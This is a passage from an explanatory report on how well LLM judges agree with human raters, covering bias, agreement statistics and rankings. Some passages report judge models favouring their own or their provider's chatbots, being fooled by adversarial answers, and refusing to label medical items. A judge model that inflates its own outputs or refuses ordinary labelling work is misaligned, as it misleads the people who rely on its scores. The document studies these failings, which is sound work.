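Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues found that the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 19 points with the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the same test, so a judge can be highly repeatable and still heavily biased.

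### Length

To test for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, the team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. GPT-4 failed on 2 of the 23 answers (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 (91.3%).

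The standard judging prompt already included an instruction to ignore length, which evidently did little for the two weaker judges, but using a stronger judge worked. The test covers only crude repetition, though, and padding with relevant but unnecessary detail is harder to detect.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between answer length and verdict in their 21 judges. This is surprising because people often prefer the longer answer, and a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation even if it has no bias. The result also comes from a single judging prompt, and I would not treat verbosity bias as solved on this evidence.

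### A judge's own answers

GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other chatbots. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers, and they offered no remedy. A controlled test would require rewriting one chatbot's answer in another's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do this.

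Researchers have since tried other ways to separate self-preference from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. It counts only the excess as self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may accept any model's mistake.

The results still conflict:

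- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges did not know who had written what and the analysis controlled for quality. Labels did matter. Judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output on coding tasks after a control for how familiar the text was to the judge.
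- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, but the size depended on the measure. The GPT model Terra gave its own answers lower scores than outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

Using a judge that is not one of the contestants, or comes from a different developer, avoids most of the problem.

### Mathematics

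GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When asked to solve the problem itself, GPT-4 correctly answered $280. When judging between answers of $115 and $295, it correctly calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer right.

GPT-4 judged answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. When prompted to solve the problem first, it failed in 6 trials, and when given its own separately written solution as a reference, it failed in 3. With only ten questions the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is large. The remedy only helps on questions the judge can solve.

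### Lower agreement in QLoRA

Another study from May 2023 was much less favourable to GPT-4. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) mainly presented a way to fine-tune language models with less memory, but it also evaluated the resulting chatbots, named Guanaco, in two tournaments. Both used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, an earlier set from some of the researchers who made MT-bench. GPT-4 judged one tournament, and three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair of answers in the other. GPT-4 and the workers could all declare ties.

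The tournaments produced Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%.

| Chatbot | Elo from people (rank) | Elo from GPT-4 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) |
| GPT-3.5 | 916 (7) | 966 (5) |
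| Bard | 909 (8) | 902 (7) |

At the system level, Dettmers and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.43 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.55. The ranks in the table give slightly higher values, 0.57 and 0.62. Most of the disagreement is over one chatbot, Guanaco-7B, which people ranked third and GPT-4 ranked last. Without it, the two rankings differ on one of 21 pairs, and τ is 0.90.

On individual comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three crowd workers with a kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.42 among the workers themselves. GPT-4 also rated itself much higher than people did. Its verdicts imply an expected win rate of 88% against an opponent rated 1000, while the human verdicts imply 73%.

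Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. Three of them judged answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to the same 80 questions, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 52.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. They then had GPT-4 explain before scoring, sampled three judgments with the answers in each order, and averaged the scores. Agreement rose to 62.5% and kappa to 0.37.

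### Why the studies differ

The 85% on MT-bench and the 0.25 in QLoRA differ partly because they are different statistics. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement on MT-bench was 66%, which would be a kappa of about 0.49 if the three outcomes were equally common. That is still about twice the QLoRA figure, so the experiments must also have differed in ways that affected agreement.

The choice of chatbots is one likely reason agreement was higher on MT-bench than in the QLoRA study. Judges and people agree less when the answers are close in quality, as discussed in a later section. MT-bench included LLaMA-13B, which lost to almost every other chatbot, while human ratings in the QLoRA study put the chatbots ranked second to sixth within 48 Elo points of each other.

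The judging procedure probably mattered too. On MT-bench, GPT-4 explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the researchers counted a tie when its verdicts for the two answer orders contradicted each other. Wang's results show that explaining first and using both orders each help. Dettmers and colleagues also compared the chatbots in both orders but still reported strong order effects in GPT-4's scores.

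The crowd workers were probably not careless, since they agreed with each other about as well as the graduate students did (63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45). But the two groups may have valued different things. On the SummEval news summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that crowd workers reached an alpha of about 0.5 with each other and at most 0.25 with experts. If something similar happened in the QLoRA study, GPT-4 could have disagreed with the crowd while agreeing with experts. Neither study had both kinds of rater judge the same answers, so it is unclear whether this happened.

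### Old votes and new chatbots

None of these experiments tested a judge on chatbots like those of late 2026. GPT-4 was both the judge and the strongest model tested, so it rarely had to assess an answer better than one it could write. Developers now often need to evaluate new models that are at least as capable as the judge.

Stanford AIMS's *MT-Bench*, a page that catalogues the benchmark's data, also lists GPT-4's ratings of 34 models but human votes on only the original six. The benchmark therefore provides no direct check of whether people would have agreed with GPT-4 about the other 28.

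Collecting more verdicts from newer judges on the old answers doesn't help much, because agreement with the 2023 votes barely distinguishes good judges from mediocre ones. Norman and colleagues measured kappas of 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-bench. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct verdict, the kappas were 0.31 and 0.88.

The MT-bench study measured helpfulness and largely left out safety, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Its conversations were text-only and two turns long, so its agreement rates don't apply to a chatbot that books flights or edits files.

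## How agreement changes with the judge model, the task and the human raters

The MT-bench agreement rates are based on 80 questions, 58 human raters and judge models from 2023. Studies with other judges, tasks and raters have found agreement ranging from near-perfect to below chance. Few of them changed only one of these three factors, so it is often hard to tell what caused a difference in agreement.

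### The judge model

Judges are easiest to compare on a task where people hardly disagree, because most disagreements between a judge and the human raters are then the judge's mistakes. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose trivia for this reason in *Judging the Judges*. Nine language models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA. Eleven language models, from the very small Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, and two string-matching rules then judged each answer "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing it with a list of accepted answers. Three people labelled a sample of 1,200 answers, and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

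Thakur and colleagues corrected for chance with Scott's π, which works like Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from how often the two raters together used each label. People reached a π of 0.96. The open models Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B reached 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.87. Smaller judges did much worse, though most of the gap didn't show in percent agreement. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers but had a π of only 0.59.

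Percent agreement and π don't show whether a judge's mistakes raise or lower a chatbot's score, so a judge with high agreement can still get the score wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a lenient judge accepts those 60 answers plus 10 wrong ones. Agreement is 90% and π is 0.78, but the chatbot's score rises from 60 to 70. If the judge had instead accepted five wrong answers and rejected five right ones, agreement would again be 90% and π would be 0.79, but the score would stay at 60.

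In the trivia study, some judges with high percent agreement gave scores that differed from human scores by 10 to 20 points. When π was above 0.80, the difference was at most about 5 points. The paper also reports differences of more than 10 points at over 90% agreement. This is impossible if both figures cover the same answers, because fewer than 10 disagreements in 100 answers can't change a score by more than 10 points.

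Most of the judges were too lenient. Thakur and colleagues estimated that when a judge was not applying the human standard, it said "correct" 69% of the time for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama-3 70B and 99% for the older Llama-2 70B. Incomplete answers caused the most trouble. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that gave part of what the question required, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Longer instructions helped the best judges slightly but made the weaker ones agree less with people.

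*Judge's Verdict* tested many more models on a similar task. The judges and three expert annotators compared 1,994 answers, mostly to questions about documents, with a correct answer and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 27 of those also passed the second test, which compared a judge's average kappa with the annotators' kappa among themselves (0.80). A selection shows how little the order follows size or release date:

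| Judge | Pearson's r | Average kappa | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.81 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.81 | yes |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.81 | yes |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.86 | 0.79 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.73 | no |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | no |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.81 | 0.72 | no |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.69 | no |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 | 0.56 | no |

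Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models agreed better with people. Size made little difference above roughly 30 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 405B agreed with them slightly less than the older Llama-3 70B did. The kappas are more informative than the count of 27 passing judges, because *Judge's Verdict* recalculates the human level, and therefore the pass mark, for each judge. As a result, Qwen2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 and Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754.

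These rankings are a poor guide to judging open-ended chat. In both studies the judge is given the right answer and mainly has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. A mid-sized model can do this well, and a stronger model's wider knowledge helps little. Stronger models do better when the judge has to work out which answer is right. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed GPT-4o on JudgeBench. People also agree far less about chat than about whether an answer matches a reference, which limits how closely a judge can agree with them.

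In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), small judge models agreed poorly with human raters when they had no reference answer. Nine people scored 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3 8B's scores correlated at 0.28 with the average human score, compared with 0.78 in *Judge's Verdict*, where judges had a reference. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.67. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the low correlations, since any two raters correlated at 0.94 or higher. The two studies used very different answers, so the missing reference may not explain the whole drop.

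Llama-3 8B scored the GPT-2 answers 23 points too high on average, even though it gave 97% of them the same score in all three runs. Its consistency therefore did not show that people would agree with its scores.

### The task

The broadest comparison of tasks is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on more than 70,000 items, prompting them with the human raters' original instructions where these existed. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on categorical ratings and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ones, but agreement varied very widely between datasets. Where the data allow it, the last column below estimates how well a single person matches the combined human ratings.

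| Dataset and task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural: which answer follows the instruction | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial: the same, with misleading answers | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| QAGS: is a summary true to the article | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat: quality of a reply, yes-or-no criteria | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990: is a chatbot's reply safe | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
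| ROSCOE-GSM8K: quality of mathematical reasoning | Spearman | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes: quality of a generated recipe | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Topical Chat: quality of a reply, graded criteria | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o did well on tasks where an instruction, a source text or a calculation largely determines the right verdict. It did badly on conversation, where raters decide whether a reply is natural or interesting. People also hardly agreed with each other on conversation, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 on Topical Chat. The 0.58 and 0.56 in the last column are higher because they compare one person's ratings with combined ratings that include that person's own. All the models' ratings of how engaging a reply was correlated weakly with people's ratings.

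The safety results need more careful interpretation because models often refused to label medical questions and answers. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable responses with random labels, which pushes kappa towards zero. On DICES the models did respond, but they tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe". That tendency explains how kappa could fall below zero, and it may reflect the caution of models in 2024 more than how well models judge in general.

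In the adversarial half of LLMBar, the worse answer is written to fool an LLM judge. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58. Mixtral 8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20, although it had the highest kappa in *Judge's Verdict*. A judge that scores well at comparing answers with a reference can evidently still choose a polished answer that ignores the instruction.

JUDGE-BENCH is less informative about chatbots than its size suggests. About three quarters of its items come from machine translation, while Topical Chat and the similar Persona Chat dataset have 60 each. The results also depend on the procedure. On Topical Chat, the 2023 G-Eval experiment found an average correlation of 0.588 for the older GPT-4, more than twice GPT-4o's 0.26. The prompts and the selection of criteria differed, and it is unclear which mattered more. In JUDGE-BENCH, asking the judge to reason before answering didn't reliably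 improve agreement.

Agreement also depends on how fine-grained the labels are. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disputes a claim. Llama 3.3 70B judged the outcomes by sorting them into four categories. Its kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was only 0.54. Where the experts agreed, Llama chose the same category 45% of the time. This rose to 85% when the four categories were merged into two, based on whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim.

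When the criteria are clearer, judge models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judge models assessed whether proposed laws were memorized or valid, and scored their structure. Their kappas against the combined labels of five experts ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91.

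Health studies show a similar spread. Li and colleagues, in their review of 134 studies, compared the results of those that reported the same measure:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Agreement tended to be higher on structured tasks than on open-ended counselling. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.92 when it scored how well a medical interview gathered information, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 on counselling responses. Small changes to the material can affect agreement as much as the type of task does. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. The medians cover only a small part of the literature and may be too high, since researchers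 have more reason to report a judge's agreement when it is good.

Measured agreement can also depend on the human standard used. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert gets easier with each expert added, so the 51% is a better measure of the judge's agreement with the experts as a group.

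In languages other than English, researchers have often not measured agreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or in languages with little available data. Eight didn't check the judge against anything. One of these, by Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023), translated MT-bench into Arabic and relied on the English agreement results to justify the judge. Two more papers checked only the judge's consistency. The other 23 compared the judge with people or known labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a dialogue judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English.

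Where researchers did check, agreement was usually weaker in low-resource languages. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that agreement dropped when judges scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Fu and Liu (2025) found an average Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3 for consistency across 25 languages. Larger models were not reliably better. A judge's agreement rate in English is therefore weak evidence about its judgments in Yorùbá or Nepali.

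### The human raters

Experts and non-experts can look for different things in the same answer, so a judge model may agree with one group and not the other. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model they tested had a higher average correlation with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is weak because they mostly rated different datasets. Non-experts judged, for example, whether a reply was plausible in a conversation, while experts judged translations and chains of reasoning. GPT-4o's correlations average about 0.65 on the three graded datasets the paper lists as non-expert and 0.45 on the ten it lists as expert, but the tasks could account for the whole difference. The paper reports separate results for the two groups only on DICES-350, where GPT-4o's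 kappa was nearly the same with experts (−0.20) as with crowd workers (−0.22).

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) also found low agreement between an LLM judge and specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. The LLM judge chose the same answer as the dietitians 68% of the time and the same answer as the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

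*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of the JUDGE-BENCH pattern. In the study, GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people in distress. Two raters with clinical training, 94 members of the public and two LLM judges then assessed the replies for three behaviours: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's account of who or what was to blame. The figures below are weighted kappas, except in the last row, which gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of how reliable one rater's scores are.

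| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the lay average | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and the lay average | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay raters with each other | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

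Both judges were closer to the experts than to the lay raters on all three behaviours, partly because the lay raters often missed endorsement. Their majority vote caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. The judges also used the same scoring guide as the experts, while the lay raters used an adapted version.

But the lay scores were also very noisy, which lowers anyone's agreement with them. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

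k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The highest correlation a scorer can expect with the lay raters' average is roughly the square root of that average's reliability. Each reply had about three lay raters, so the reliability for endorsement is 3 × 0.08 / 1.16, or 0.21, and the ceiling is about 0.45, not far above the judges' 0.34 and 0.40. For soothing, the ceiling is about 0.73 and the judges reached only 0.40 and 0.42, so noise in the lay ratings can't explain all of the shortfall. The expert figures are limited too, since they cover only about 60 replies. The judges' 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement don't show that they outperform the experts, because the average of two people's ratings is easier to match than one person's.

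Crowd workers also did worse than LLMs at labelling text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), LLMs agreed less with human coders on tasks where the coders agreed less with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the LLMs did on every task. When an LLM judge and a crowd worker disagree, the crowd worker may therefore be the less reliable of the two.

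Even trained raters can be an unreliable standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared each analysis with the court's reasoning and scored how thoroughly the analysis covered four legal steps. The judges agreed with each other far more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, but the judges' scores correlated with the students' average score at only 0.16 to 0.33.

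Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The judges were reliable only on thoroughness, since their alpha on conciseness was 0.08. The conclusion about validity is also less certain than it looks. The students usually gave scores of 4 or 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues attribute the low human alpha to this narrow range, which would also lower the judges' correlations with the students.

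If 0.09 is the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of 0.23, which limits any judge's agreement with that average to about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is modest against that ceiling, but much better than it would be against a ceiling of 1. All three judges and all three students also ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. The judges may well share a standard that differs from the students', as Raina and colleagues believe, but testing this would take more raters or analyses that differ more in quality.

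### Which results can be compared

| Judge | Task | Human raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia with accepted answers (Thakur and colleagues) | One person per answer | Scott's π | 0.87 |
| Llama-3 70B | Trivia with accepted answers (Thakur and colleagues) | One person per answer | Scott's π | 0.88 |
| Llama-3 70B | Answers compared with a reference (*Judge's Verdict*) | Three experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 |
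| GPT-5-chat | Answers compared with a reference (*Judge's Verdict*) | Three experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 |
| Llama-3 8B | Answers compared with a reference (*Judge's Verdict*) | Average of three experts | Pearson's r | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 8B | GPT-2 answers, no reference (Tiwari) | Average of nine people | Pearson's r | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Following instructions, natural pairs (Bavaresco and colleagues) | Experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.84 |
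| GPT-4o | Conversation, yes-or-no criteria (Bavaresco and colleagues) | Experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.05 |
| An LLM judge | Pairs of nutrition answers (Szymanski and colleagues) | Dietitians | Percent agreement | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Endorsement in emotional support (Chi and colleagues) | Average of two experts | Weighted kappa | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Endorsement in emotional support (Chi and colleagues) | Average of about three lay raters | Weighted kappa | 0.34 |
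| GPT-5.5 | Thoroughness of legal analysis (Raina and colleagues) | Average of three law students | Spearman's ρ | 0.33 |

Two judges can be compared directly only if they scored the same answers and their agreement with the same human raters was calculated using the same measure. The table has two such pairs: GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B on trivia, and Llama-3 70B and GPT-5-chat in *Judge's Verdict*. The two Claude Sonnet 5 rows can show a difference between groups of raters, if the reader allows for the noise in the lay raters' scores. The two GPT-4o rows show a difference between tasks, although kappa also depends on how common each label is.

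The other rows aren't comparable enough to rank. Llama-3 8B's two correlations come from different answers and people. GPT-5.5's 0.33 and Llama-3 70B's 0.81 don't show that GPT-5.5 is the worse judge, because the tasks, measures and human ceilings all differ. The dietitians' 68% isn't comparable with any of the coefficients, or with GPT-4's MT-bench figure of 85%, which excludes ties.

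## From single verdicts to rankings, with one judge or several

An LLM judge that often disagrees with people about individual answers can still rank chatbots as people do, as long as its errors don't favour one chatbot too strongly. Using more prompts or more judges doesn't reliably remove such a bias.

### Win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings

The simplest way to summarize verdicts is a win rate, but a chatbot can get a high one by facing only weak opponents. Some benchmarks avoid this by comparing every chatbot with the same baseline answers. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength.

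The model gives each chatbot i a strength θᵢ and assumes that it beats chatbot j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. In the version that Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, describe, ties again count as half a win, and the strengths go onto the Elo scale:

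rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Arena's fitting program is open source, so anyone can apply the same calculation to an LLM judge's verdicts.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of their comparisons, B beats C in 75% of theirs, and A never meets C. A 75% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of ln 3, or 191 Elo points. A is therefore 382 points ahead of C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time. This prediction assumes that a single number per chatbot describes people's preferences. If people actually preferred C to A, no set of ratings would fit all three results.

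### Random error and judge bias

Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y overall, and a judge picks X on 60% of prompts. Over 100 independent prompts, the judge will pick X more often than Y about 98% of the time. The table gives this probability for other cases, with an even split decided by a coin flip.

| Judge picks X on | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
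| 60% of prompts | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 52% of prompts | 55% | 66% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 48% of prompts | 45% | 34% | 10% | under 0.1% |

At 48% the judge slightly favours the wrong chatbot, and each additional prompt makes it more likely to rank the pair wrongly. The error bars shrink just as they do at 52%, so their size doesn't show whether the ranking is wrong.

Errors that are equally common in both directions can't produce the 48% case. If people prefer X on a share w of prompts, and the judge contradicts them at the same rate e whichever chatbot they chose, the judge's win rate for X is

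0.5 + (w − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

As long as e is below one half, this stays on the same side of 50% as w. With w at 70% and e at 30%, the judge gives X a win rate of 58%. X's lead is smaller, so it takes more prompts to detect, but the order is still right. The order can reverse only if the judge errs against X more often than against Y, which is judge bias. High agreement on single verdicts doesn't rule out such bias, as a later section proves.

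The calculation also assumes independent prompts. A hundred prompts that are variations on ten tasks tell a researcher less than a hundred unrelated ones.

### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and JuStRank

Early evidence on rankings was encouraging. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each chatbot's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers. The judge favoured long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) used a regression to estimate what each chatbot's win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

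Arena-Hard followed in April 2024. It consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and GPT-4 compares each chatbot's answers with those of another version of GPT-4. LMSYS (2024) reported 89% agreement with Arena, based on the top 20 Arena models of 13 April 2024 that were also on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The 89% is a score of 0.89 rather than a share of pairs, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings confidently agree on every pair of models and −1 means that they confidently disagree on every pair.

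Both results describe one judge and the chatbots of one period. Kargi and Salinas point out that on the Arena-Hard leaderboard of May 2026, Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79% with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The stated margins of error, 2 and 2.5 points, cover the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

*JuStRank* (Gera et al., 2025) had 48 judge set-ups rank the same chatbots and compared each ranking with a human-based leaderboard. The set-ups that gave the best single verdicts did not always produce the best rankings.

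Kargi and Salinas found a similar split between single verdicts and rankings with newer judges. Eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, each judged about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 chatbots. With ties included, they agreed with the human voter only 44% to 48.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.15 and 0.23. Yet their rankings of the chatbots had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. Each chatbot appeared in roughly 900 battles, so much of the random error in single verdicts cancelled out.

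The judges estimated the gaps between chatbots less accurately than their order. All eight rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low, and their ratings were off by 46 Elo points on average. Kargi and Salinas trace this to the way researchers turn scores into verdicts. Scores of 9 and 8 count as the same "win" as scores of 8 and 2, even though voters' agreement with the judge rose from 53% for the smallest score differences to 85% for differences above 4.

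Their remedy is to replace each win with a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here s is the difference between the two scores, and β is a constant fitted to human votes on other chatbots. For DeepSeek-V3.2, β was 0.36, so a one-point lead means a 59% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a six-point lead means a 90% chance. The average error fell from 46 points to 18, while the rankings hardly changed. The method still can't order chatbots with similar ratings, because its 90% intervals for a new chatbot's rating were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, and a 74-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 60%.

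### Five current judges on the same 4,000 battles

In November 2026, Han and Kim published a direct test of whether a ranking holds when the judge changes. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts. Five judges from three providers then assessed 4,000 Arena battles from April to July 2025, with each pair of answers presented in both orders. The battles involved nine chatbots in 33 pairings. Han and Kim excluded battles in which the voter had declared a tie or rejected both answers.

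Han and Kim predicted that the judges would do badly on single verdicts, with a median kappa below 0.6, but rank the chatbots well, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.8. The first prediction was correct, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median τ was only 0.67.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's τ | Chatbot pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
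| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

The last column covers the 23 pairings in which voters had a statistically significant favourite. It shows in how many of these the judge also had one, and how often the two favourites matched. When Luna had a significant favourite, it matched the voters' favourite half the time, no better than chance.

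Two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched the voters more closely than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so its result may not reflect the model's best performance.

The judges' treatment of different providers explains much of the table. Voters put the three Anthropic chatbots in the last three places. Compared with voters, Luna raised the win rate of Anthropic's chatbots by about 25 points, Opus by 10 and Sonnet by 7. Both Opus and Sonnet moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. Haiku and Flash-Lite were biased against Anthropic's chatbots about as much as Opus was biased towards them, but these chatbots were already at the bottom. Flash-Lite also favoured Google's two chatbots, which voters had ranked first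 and fourth. The high τ of these two judges is therefore partly luck. If Anthropic's chatbots were the best in the set, the same biases could seriously distort the ranking.

Collecting more verdicts did not correct the biased judges. Han and Kim took the 23 pairings with a clear human lead (a win rate of at least 60%) and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human result from 25 verdicts in 22 pairings, while human votes needed 50 or more in 8 pairings. So where these two judges agreed with the voters' overall preference, their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. Sonnet never reached a reliable result in 6 of the pairings, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16.

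The study also tested repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider, a common safeguard for researchers who have no human votes. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku filtered out most of Luna's mistakes, but it left only eight of the 23 pairings with a conclusion, and seven of those conclusions were right. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree changed nothing, because they were right on the same 22 pairings and wrong on the same one. Without human votes, a researcher can't tell which of these situations applies.

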